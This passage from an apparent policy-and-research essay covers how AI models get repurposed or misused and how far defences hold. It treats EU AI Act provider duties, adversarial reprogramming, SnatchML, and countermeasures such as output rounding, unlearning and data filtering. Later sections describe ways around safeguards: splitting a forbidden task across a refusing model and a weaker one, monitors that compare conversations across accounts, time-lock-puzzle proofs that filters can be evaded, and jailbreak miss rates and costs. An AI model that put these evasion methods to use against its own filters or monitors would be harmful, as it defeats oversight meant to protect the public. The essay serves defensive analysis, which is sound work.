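CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. Although the company doesn't change the model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose. It then has to meet the provider's obligations, including assessing whether the system complies with the Act.

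The original provider is no longer responsible as the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Acceptable-use rules could therefore affect a provider's legal duties, though a rule that only sets conditions, such as Anthropic's requirement of human review for hiring decisions, may not be enough for this exemption.

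The purpose of a general assistant is often hard to establish. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) advises companies to look at a system's instructions, promotional materials and technical documents. But these may not settle the purpose of an office chatbot that personnel staff use to summarise CVs or compare candidates, which CERRE considers a grey area. An AI agent might also gradually take on high-risk work without anyone having chosen that purpose.

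CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. Its series of papers received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple. CERRE's concern is reasonable, but a high threshold would let an employer avoid the rules for recruitment software by ranking applicants with a chatbot. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

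These duties don't apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed this part of the Act until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the date as August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

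National authorities will usually have to enforce the rules against a company that repurposes someone else's model. The European Union's amending law gives the AI Office sole responsibility mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Much of the use that providers forbid also falls outside Article 25. Running fake dating profiles or sending spam doesn't make a system high-risk, so providers have to rely on their contracts and on other laws.

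### A framed owner and a dishonest one

Article 25 offers some protection to a model's owner when a hijacker secretly teaches the model a second task. The owner's documents still describe the model as a tool for sorting photographs, so the owner can argue that its intended purpose never changed. The rule also covers third parties, and a court might treat the hijacker as the provider if the hidden task were high-risk. However, it is unclear whether a secret table for translating labels would count as changing a system's intended purpose, and an anonymous hijacker would be hard to bring to court.

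Good records would help the owner prove the tampering. Article 26 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The article doesn't require this of someone who runs a harmless image classifier, though hijackers might well choose a harmless model to hide a task in. That owner would still be wise to keep the training data and a record of queries.

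The camera owner who uses an emotion-recognition model to track members of a minority is in a different legal position. The Act already classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so the rule about systems that become high-risk doesn't fit. The owner would still break the duty to follow the vendor's instructions. The owner might also become the provider by making a "substantial modification", which CERRE thinks likely when, for example, a retailer adapts a hiring tool to judge existing employees for promotion. With SnatchML, however, the owner leaves the model alone and analyses its outputs with separate software, so a lawyer could argue that the system itself hasn't changed. (Data protection law and the Act's outright bans on certain practices may apply to the tracking regardless.)

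Proving any of this would be difficult, because the logs that the Act requires come from the approved system and the separate software may leave no trace in them. Deployers must report risks and serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities, but police forces don't have to include sensitive operational data. A vendor could therefore learn very little about misuse by the police, who can do more harm with such a system than most other customers.

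## Can a model be built so that it resists repurposing?

Bans and lawsuits come only after misuse has started, and they do little against people who run a model on their own computers. Developers have therefore looked for ways to make models harder to repurpose. Most of the measures tested so far either stop only one kind of attack or make the model worse at its intended tasks.

### Adversarial training

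Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier harder to fool. The developer alters pictures slightly so that the model mislabels them, then trains the model to label them correctly. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an Inception V3 classifier trained this way to read handwritten digits. It read 97.52% of the 10,000 test images correctly, one image fewer than the ordinary version, which read 97.53%.

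They offered three likely reasons:

- **The goal is different.** Adversarial training teaches a model to avoid particular mistakes, such as taking a cat for a computer. An attacker who reprograms the model wants it to do a new task, and no photograph has to be mislabelled along the way.
- **The changes are larger.** The training covers small alterations that a person would hardly notice, while an adversarial program can push every pixel in the frame to its limit.
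- **The data are different.** The model learns to resist altered versions of its own photographs, and this may not carry over to digits inside a coloured frame.

Elsayed and colleagues didn't test these reasons separately, and they tried only one adversarially trained model on one easy task. Still, a provider would lose a lot of accuracy for so little protection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, measured that loss on a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training stopped 56.6% of attempts to cause errors with changes of up to 3% of the pixel range, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 7 percentage points.

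### Switching parts of the model at random

Wang and colleagues proposed a different defence, which they describe as the first against adversarial reprogramming. They divide a network into blocks and build several versions of each block, called channels, with the same structure but different weights. For each query, the network picks one channel per block at random. With two blocks of 30 channels each, a query can take any of 900 paths, and an adversarial program has to work on most of them.

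Every path also has to do the original task well, so the developer trains the channels of the first block and freezes them, then trains the second block while the first keeps switching between its channels. This trains the later channels to work with any earlier one.

To test the defence, Wang and colleagues reprogrammed a CIFAR-10 classifier to read digits. A frame around the digit worked poorly on such a small network, so they gave the attacker a stronger tool, a trainable layer that recalculates each pixel from a small patch around it. The unprotected network then reached 90.53% accuracy with two-by-two-pixel patches and 95.07% with three-by-three patches. They report that switching reduced this accuracy significantly, and by more than the other defences they compared, but they show the protected network's results only as curves on a graph.

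The protection reduced accuracy only slightly. The unprotected classifier correctly labelled 79.17% of the photographs from its original task, and the version with 30 channels per block labelled 78.69%. Adding blocks can reduce accuracy more. With five channels per block, accuracy was 78.74% for two blocks but 74.92% for three. The developer also has to train and store all the channels, which is manageable for a small image classifier but would be very expensive for a large language model.

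Wang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the switching, but only in their misclassification experiments. In those experiments, the two stronger attacks still succeeded 51.1% and 54.5% of the time, compared with 100% against three other defences based on randomness. All their attackers could see the weights, and Zheng and colleagues point out that nobody had tried the defence against black-box reprogramming.

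Switching paths might work better against a black-box attacker, who looks for tiny differences, such as a loss that falls from 2.00 to 1.98 when the program changes slightly. Suppose that switching makes each reading vary at random by about 0.1 (an invented figure). The difference between two readings then varies by about 0.14, which hides the 0.02 drop. The attacker can average repeated readings, but needs about 50 of each to bring the variation down to 0.02. At that rate, the 10,230 queries that Tsai and colleagues sent to Microsoft's service would become about half a million, and the bill would rise from $20 to about $1,000. This would deter some attackers, and a provider would notice the repeated queries more easily.

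### Cleaning the inputs

A provider can also alter each picture before the model sees it, for example by blurring or compressing it, to try to damage any adversarial program. Cerreta and Costa (2026) state in *Everyone's a little bit racist* that this disrupts reprogramming, but they offer no experiment or citation to support the claim.

But their own measurements, which concern a rival attack, suggest that altering the images offers little protection. They searched for a fixed mask of tints, brightness changes and distortions that would make a classifier respond differently to two groups of people. With the best mask, a commercial classifier for pornographic and violent images could distinguish photographs of black people from photographs of white people with 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they then shifted, blurred, compressed or brightened the masked pictures, accuracy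 fell by at most 2.1 percentage points.

The masks probably survived because they consist of broad patches of colour and brightness. An adversarial program made of fine noise might be more fragile, because blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so a +1 next to a −1 becomes roughly 0. The claim about reprogramming is therefore plausible, at least for an attacker who doesn't expect cleaning.

An attacker who expects the blur can search for a program that works after blurring. A black-box attacker would do this without knowing about the blur, because every test query passes through it. Random alterations are harder to plan for, but Cerreta and Costa tested only fixed ones. Heavy cleaning also removes detail that honest customers need, such as the edge of a skin lesion.

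Cropping the edges of every picture would remove most of a frame, but an attacker can instead blend a program with the whole picture, as Englert and Lazić did.

### Returning labels or rounded scores

Black-box reprogramming and SnatchML both depend on the scores that a classifier returns, so a provider could try to hinder them by returning fewer scores, or none. *SoK* (2023), an overview of black-box attacks, distinguishes services that return every score, those that return scores for only the few most likely labels, and those that return only one label. Google's image service has tens of thousands of labels, and an honest customer is unlikely to want a score for each.

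Rounding a model's output probabilities removes some of the information an attacker needs. For example, if the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98, the probability of the chosen label rises from 0.1353 to 0.1381, but both values round to 0.14 at two decimal places.

| What the service returns | Before the change | After the change | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimals | 0.1353 | 0.1381 | The change helped |
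| Two decimals | 0.14 | 0.14 | Nothing |
| The top label only | "Tench" | "Tench" | Nothing |

The attacker can respond by making larger changes. A change that lowers the loss to 1.80 raises the probability to 0.17, which is visible even after rounding. Larger changes give a cruder estimate of the slope, so rounding makes the search slower and less accurate but doesn't prevent it.

Returning only labels is a stronger measure. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that the usual estimates then fail because a small change in the input rarely changes the label. But it also presents a way to cause misclassifications using labels alone, and Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed text classifiers that returned nothing else. Their accuracy averaged 81.7% across 15 combinations of model and task, compared with 90.8% for an attacker with the weights. The gap ranged from less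 than 2 percentage points to almost 27. Their black-box attacker also had to know the classifier's vocabulary and tune the search carefully.

Withholding scores does even less against an attacker who has a good surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues compared surrogates reprogrammed with and without the service's scores on ten image datasets. Average accuracy was 50.4% with the scores and 45.3% without them, so a provider could have reduced accuracy by only about 5 percentage points by returning no scores.

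Showing only the label should weaken SnatchML more, because it identifies people by comparing whole sets of scores. If an attacker uses an emotion model with six labels to identify 40 people and sees only the label, each label can stand for at most one person, so the attacker can name at most six people. With equal numbers of photographs per person, accuracy can't exceed 6 in 40, or 15%. With the scores visible, accuracy was 23% and 32% on the two networks that leaked the most.

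Returning a shortened list of scores protects much less. Ghorbel and colleagues tried SnatchML on an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels, using only the 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 highest scores. SnatchML's accuracy rose with the number of scores but levelled off at around 100, so withholding the lowest 900 would give a provider almost no protection.

Attackers can also reconstruct hidden scores. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) describes how to do this for a different attack, which infers facts about a model's training data as a whole. The attacker adds random noise to an input many times and counts the resulting labels. If 70 of 100 noisy copies get the label "happiness" and 30 get "surprise", those shares can serve as rough scores. The attack was weaker with these rough scores but still worked. According to *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold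 Queries* (2026), researchers recovered hidden scores from language models in 2024 through a setting that lets customers make chosen words more likely. They adjusted the setting until a word just became the model's answer, which revealed how far behind it had been. Both methods require many similar queries, so they work best when nobody is monitoring the attacker.

Cerreta and Costa suggest recalibrating a model's scores, which makes its probabilities less extreme without changing its top label. They didn't test this. Recalibration would shrink the differences that their attack relies on, but an attacker who receives enough decimals could still measure them.

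Restricting outputs also makes a service less useful to honest customers. A clinic may want a doctor to check every scan with even a 5% chance of disease, and it can't do that if the service returns only the label "healthy". Restricting outputs therefore suits a photo-sorting service better than a medical one. It does nothing to stop a camera owner who runs the model locally and can read its internal features.

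### Teaching a model to be bad at a named task

Ghorbel and colleagues tried two countermeasures that change the model itself. The first, meta-unlearning, trains a model on its original task and makes it worse at a task that the developer wants to block. Each round has two steps:

1. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the original task, such as recognising emotions.
2. Adjust them slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the forbidden task, such as identifying people.

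The second step has to be much smaller than the first because the two tasks share some features. The researchers gave it a hundredth of the first step's weight and found that stronger unlearning damaged the original task too much.

They tested the result against SnatchML and against a better-equipped attacker with enough labelled examples to train a separate network for the forbidden task. Each cell below gives accuracy without meta-unlearning, then with it.

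| Original task and forbidden task | Network | Original task | Attacker with a trained network | SnatchML, from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion; identity | 2D-CNN | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
| Emotion; identity | ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 41% → 11% | 21% → 27% |
| Emotion; identity | MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |
| Gender; ethnicity | 2D-CNN | 87% → 65% | 51% → 15% | 29% → 27% |
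| Gender; ethnicity | ResNet-9 | 88% → 76% | 44% → 16% | 28% → 32% |
| Gender; ethnicity | MobileNet | 85% → 67% | 46% → 45% | 29% → 30% |
| Pneumonia; viral or bacterial | 2D-CNN | 80% → 63% | 70% → 38% | 54% → 62% |
| Pneumonia; viral or bacterial | ResNet-9 | 83% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 60% → 63% |
| Pneumonia; viral or bacterial | MobileNet | 79% → 75% | 67% → 59% | 66% → 60% |

Meta-unlearning often worked well against the attacker with a trained network, but SnatchML, the attack the paper is about, became more accurate in six of the nine tests. Accuracy on the original task fell in eight of them, with the emotion models losing between 16 and 33 points. Few customers would buy an emotion-recognition model whose accuracy had dropped from 95% to 62%.

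SnatchML may still work on a model trained to fail at naming people, because it relies on similar pictures getting similar outputs, and the training doesn't necessarily remove that similarity.

The 38% accuracy in distinguishing viral from bacterial pneumonia shows another weakness. The model still contains information about the correct diagnosis, and because there are only two possible answers, an attacker who noticed the pattern could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time.

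The developer also has to know the forbidden task in advance and have labelled examples of it. A vendor of emotion-recognition software could reasonably expect someone to try to identify people with it. Anticipating every other trait a customer might want to extract would be much harder, and blocking each additional task might reduce accuracy further.

### Removing spare capacity

The second countermeasure is compression. Ghorbel and colleagues trained each network at 14 reduced widths, from a tenth to three quarters of the original, and chose the version that best balanced low loss on the original task with a small number of weights. They don't need to name a forbidden task to do this.

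| Hidden task | Network and width kept | Original task | SnatchML, from scores | SnatchML, from internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying 40 people | 2D-CNN, 50% | 96.7% → 94.1% | 31.9% → 28.9% | 56.4% → 52.3% |
| Identifying 40 people | ResNet-9, 10% | 93.7% → 93.5% | 23.2% → 14.4% | 47.9% → 35.9% |
| Identifying 40 people | MobileNet, 45% | 93.9% → 91.5% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 7.6% → 6.6% |
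| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 2D-CNN, 10% | 77.6% → 76.4% | 54.4% → 56.4% | 78.7% → 75.9% |
| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | ResNet-9, 10% | 85.3% → 85.1% | 76.4% → 54.1% | 78.7% → 75.6% |
| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | MobileNet, 10% | 80.1% → 78.0% | 54.4% → 48.2% | 75.1% → 63.3% |

Compression lowered performance on the original task by at most 2.6 points, far less than meta-unlearning did, and a smaller network is cheaper to run. ResNet-9 gave the best results. At a tenth of its normal width, it performed the original task almost as well as before, while an attacker who saw only its scores could barely tell the two kinds of pneumonia apart.

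With access to the internal features, the same attacker was still right 75.6% of the time. The compressed network's scores no longer revealed the answer, but the network still calculated it internally. Compression therefore gives a hospital that offers the model online some protection from outsiders, but it does very little to protect patients from a hospital that misuses the model. The benefit varies a lot between networks, so a developer would have to measure it for each model.

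This approach doesn't suit general language models, which people buy because they can do many tasks. Developers try to remove particular knowledge from these models instead.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't screen prompts or close accounts. The developer therefore has to build any protection into the model before releasing it.

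Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The company then tested how well the model could find and exploit software weaknesses in a controlled environment. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

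The filtering thus doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor had scored only 33%. Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so the filtering prevented about a sixth of the rise.

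Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming ability, which probably explains the small effect. Finding a weakness in a program requires reading code, understanding what it does and noticing where it can go wrong, and programmers do the same when they fix bugs. A developer could remove more of this ability to find weaknesses only by making the model worse at programming.

A model that is worse at finding software weaknesses is also less useful to defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open models let more organisations check their own software for weaknesses. InternetUA reported that Moonshot also planned to publish the weights by November 4. An attacker with the weights and suitable examples can train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

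### Open models that resist retraining

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of training a model to make such retraining harder. During training, the developer simulates an attack by retraining a copy of the model on a forbidden task. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same retraining would be less effective, while keeping the model useful for permitted tasks. In a small experiment, this largely stopped a language model from learning to infer people's gender from text, but the model could still learn to recognise their professions.

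The developer has to choose the forbidden task in advance, as with meta-unlearning, and also has to guess how an attacker will retrain the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied a similar method to larger language models and reported that the protection survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the retraining procedure, even just a different random order of examples, could defeat the protection. An attacker can try many variations on a private computer and needs only one to succeed.

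Keeping a model from learning something seems easier than making it forget, and filtering the training data has given more durable results in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

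This looks much better than Moonshot's result, which may be partly due to the subject. Facts about dangerous viruses fill a fairly small and recognisable part of the written record, while the skills needed for hacking are spread through ordinary programming. The biology models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, which filtering cannot prevent. Filtering therefore hinders a novice who doesn't know what to look for more than an expert who already has the relevant papers.

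### Topic and length limits on a support bot

A deployer usually can't change the model it rents, but it can restrict what its own product accepts and returns. A support bot, for example, can have a list of permitted topics and a cap on the length of answers. A separate classifier that checks each question before it reaches the model enforces a topic limit better than a system prompt, which customers can override.

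Real customers don't keep to tidy topics, though. Someone who asks a restaurant's bot about sesame may go on to ask what an allergic reaction looks like. A bank's customer may need a spreadsheet formula to add up the payments in a downloaded statement, which looks a lot like a request for code. If the bot refuses, the customer will probably phone the company. Suppose that a call costs $5 and an unwanted programming answer costs 2 cents. One mistaken refusal then costs as much as 250 answers to freeloaders. (Both prices are invented, but calls to human staff are generally far more expensive than a page of generated text.)

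Length caps have a similar problem. A cap of 400 tokens per answer, more than Nik Kale's estimate for a whole normal support conversation, would cut off most programs, but also a long set of repair instructions. A freeloader can get around it by asking the bot to continue. The model has to reread the earlier text each time, so splitting a 2,000-token program into five answers adds 4,000 tokens of rereading, which the deployer usually pays for too. A cap on the whole conversation would prevent this but would hurt customers with the most complicated problems.

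Both limits are better at preventing theft than at preventing harm. A fraudster could ask a bank's bot to write a polite message telling customers that their card has been blocked and asking them to confirm their details. Neither limit would stop this request, because it is about banking and the answer is well under 400 tokens.

A deployer can prevent most repurposing by limiting the bot to answers that staff have written. Such a bot can't produce a program or a scam email, whatever anyone asks. But it also can't help customers with problems the staff didn't foresee, and companies often install a language model to handle those problems.

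## What can technical defences not prevent?

Unless a product gives only pre-written answers, it has to handle requests that nobody foresaw, and the provider has to judge them by what it can observe. Better detectors would improve those judgements, but they can't supply facts missing from the request or monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer.

### The same request can serve opposite purposes

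Suppose a customer uploads a photograph of a face and 10,000 stills from railway cameras, and asks which stills show the same person. The customer may be looking for a lost child or for a dissident in hiding. The pictures and the question could be identical in both cases, so even a perfect filter could not reliably distinguish them from the request alone. Whether the request is misuse depends on who the customer is, what authority they have and what they will do with the answer.

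Customers could explain their purpose, but someone who is lying can give the same explanation. A provider that wants more certainty has to check something outside the conversation, such as a police force's written authority. Anthropic does something similar when it adjusts its safeguards for vetted security and life-science users.

This limit applies to some kinds of misuse much more than others. A request for 15 invented headlines about a politician leaves little doubt about its purpose. Requests for help with face comparison, security testing and virus research are harder to judge because honest people need the same help, and misuse in these areas can do grave harm.

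Treating all off-task use of a narrow image classifier as misuse would also rule out legitimate uses, because reprogramming is an accepted way to adapt a model. Hospitals often have few labelled scans, and getting more is expensive because experts have to label them. The usual remedy is to further train a model that was first trained on ordinary photographs, which requires access to its weights. Tsai and colleagues offered reprogramming as an alternative for researchers who can only send queries, and it was more accurate than further training on their three medical tasks.

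Two of those tasks, detecting diabetic eye disease and classifying skin lesions, were the same kinds of task that Zheng and colleagues used as the "attacks" in their test of stateful detection. If a provider had run their detector on a real service, a successful detection could have led the provider to close a medical researcher's account. The provider might still have good reason to forbid such work, since a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient. But the detector only identifies repurposing, and the provider's rules determine whether that repurposing is misuse.

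### Harmless parts of a forbidden task

A misuser can also divide a forbidden task into parts that are each permitted. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone could request the pieces of a malicious program in separate conversations and then combine them. It cites the same idea in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots each do something innocent and together poison a person.

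*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extended the idea to several models. Many forbidden tasks have a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A misuser can give the hard part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the easy part to a weaker model that rarely refuses, so the strong model contributes to the harm without producing a harmful answer.

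The main test used 100 programming problems with three possible security flaws each. The goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never succeeded alone because it almost always refused.

| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
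| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

When Llama 2 70B did both parts itself, it succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so its gain came from the strong model's work, not just from splitting the task. It was also the most favourable case, as Mixtral gained only six percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment's main weakness is that one AI model wrote the problems and another judged the programs. The benefit also depends on the subject. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that splitting tasks helped modestly on cybersecurity questions and more on biology questions.

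Splitting a task requires some knowledge of how the parts fit together, so it should be more useful to experts than to novices. In the extreme case, someone could get any text from a model one letter at a time, but only if they already knew the text. This knowledge may be becoming less necessary, because a model can do some of the planning. Jones and colleagues had Mixtral generate harmless tasks related to a hacking script, get solutions from Claude 3 Opus and use them as examples. Mixtral's success rate on 130 scripts rose from 10.8% to 21.5%.

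The natural response is to monitor related conversations together, which has worked in at least one serious case. Brown and colleagues describe it, citing a 2025 Anthropic report. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic discovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

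Brown and colleagues also built an attack of this kind. On its own, an openly available model could solve none of a set of hard hacking exercises. It solved 37% to 40% of them by giving pieces of the work to copies of a stronger model without revealing the overall aim. At a modest rate of false alarms, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks. It caught nearly all attacks split up within a single conversation.

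Their monitor for groups of accounts did better. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, it stopped at least one request in 85% of the attacks, but it also refused something in 4.3% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9% of innocent conversations to catch as many attacks. On a service with 10 million innocent conversations, 4.3% would mean 430,000 interruptions. With interruptions limited to 1.47% of innocent conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

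Comparing requests can reveal misuse only if the suspicious parts reach the same provider. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Claude's provider would have received only ordinary programming exercises, such as a request for a web page that accepts uploaded pictures safely. The misuser then used another model to add a security flaw. Thousands of honest developers send similar requests, so comparing them more carefully wouldn't help. The virus research platform that Anthropic uncovered similarly used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Providers can share what they know about such customers, but no provider sees the requests sent to a model running on a private computer.

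### What the impossibility proofs establish

Glukhov and colleagues have tried to prove that filters that judge the meaning of a text can't work, however well their developers build them. They give two main arguments.

A filter can't always tell a harmful program from a harmless one. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, implies that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Virus scanners can't identify every harmful program either, but they still catch a lot of malware, so a filter can be useful without being perfect.

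The other argument is that a filter would have to block everything to be sure of stopping every harmful answer written in code. This assumes that the model can use a code that the user can decode and the filter can't, and that a harmful text is still harmful when encoded. Under those assumptions, any innocent-looking text could be a harmful one in code.

This proof holds only if the model applies the code correctly and the filter sees only the answer. It also requires the filter to be certain, while a real filter can act on probabilities. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the answer, and that they didn't consider methods that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic now uses both. Neither method is guaranteed to work, but the proof doesn't show that they fail.

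*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it protects. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that take a set amount of computation to open, even with many computers working at once. A request hidden in such a puzzle can look like random variation in an innocent prompt. A fast filter doesn't have time to open the puzzle, but the model does.

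One proof shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a set of harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How far it holds in practice |
|---|---|
| The filter has much less computing power than the model | Usually true, because a large filter would add cost and delay |
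| The filter has no access to the model's internals | True for many outside regulators and deployers, but a provider can read its own model's activity |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Unproven, but a standard assumption in cryptography |
| The model opens the puzzle and obeys what is inside | True of the model constructed for the proof; ordinary models aren't built to do this |

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) supports the first row. It describes filters that must accept or reject a text after a quick, fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length.

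The proof shows only that at least one model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs behaves in a contrived way. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they answer that an outside body's filter has to work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on a filter without seeing the weights. It is much weaker when applied to a provider, which has to protect only its own models and can inspect and retrain them. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates the theorem.

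Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check a model's answers, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. But they define harm so that recognising it takes more computation than the filter can do. They accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, as it often is in a scam email. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients.

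Practical tests give the theory some support. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two openly available filters. Llama Guard missed 34% of them, and between 66% and 88% after the researchers disguised the text in ways a capable model could undo. ShieldGemma missed 79% without a disguise and between 78% and 92% with one. Both filters are small, with 8 billion and 2 billion weights, and a prompt that gets past a filter doesn't necessarily produce a useful answer. Quanta Magazine also reports that another team got disguised requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

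Having less computing power than the model they guard is a weakness of separate filters, but a provider can narrow this gap by spending more on them. The provider can also use probes to look inside the model, as Anthropic does, which an outside filter can't do.

### Models and abilities outside the provider's control

Once a developer has published a model's weights, its acceptable-use rules apply only as licence terms, if the licence includes them. The developer could sue someone who broke them, but it would first have to learn about the breach from someone else.

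Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails, and methods for making models resist such changes have had mixed results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

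How much this matters depends on what the open models can do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Open models had not fully caught up with closed ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in preliminary tests that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest closed models. But according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was the best open-weight model so far on these tests, and it did not refuse to help develop attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, was much better at hacking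 than K3, although Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from its training.

Screening the best closed models seems to delay misuse in cybersecurity by months. That delay can be valuable if software companies use it to find and fix weaknesses. Screening does little against fake news or scam emails, because an older open model can already write them well enough.

Even without publishing any weights, a provider can lose the means to monitor how a model's ability is used. With the single-pass method of 2026, for instance, a customer makes one round of queries and then uses a local copy instead of the service. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this helps people who work in remote places without a reliable connection. Each copy is also much narrower than the original model, since it is good at sorting only one kind of picture. But if the provider forbids that task, it has no later queries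 in which to notice the misuse.

### How far higher costs deter misuse

Glukhov and colleagues argue that misuse is a security problem, and that providers should manage it with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A defence that can't prevent misuse can still be worth having if it makes misuse slower, more expensive or easier to trace.

There is good evidence that providers can make their safeguards harder to bypass. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many requests, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

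Safeguards protect against some kinds of misuse better than others, and some models have stronger safeguards than others. Davies reported that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted jailbreaks, and he credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while bypassing those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each.

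A one-time cost deters misuse less than these figures suggest. If a $300 jailbreak works for 1,000 requests, it adds 30 cents to the cost of each. If the provider instead closes each $30 account after ten requests, the same 1,000 requests cost $3,000. (The account price and the numbers of requests are invented.) Bans and identity checks can therefore do more against bulk misuse than a filter that a misuser has to defeat only once. A misuser can also switch to the least protected model that is good enough for the task, so one careful provider may only move the misuse elsewhere.

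Casual users are probably the easiest to stop. Someone who asks for a threatening message in a moment of anger is unlikely to spend five hours on a jailbreak. Opportunists weigh the cost against the expected gain, so a few hundred dollars may deter a small-time fraudster but not a gang that expects to make $50,000. Long attempts also leave more evidence. When six testers attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor for two months, it caught many ordinary jailbreaks because the testers kept reusing variants of the same prompts under different accounts.

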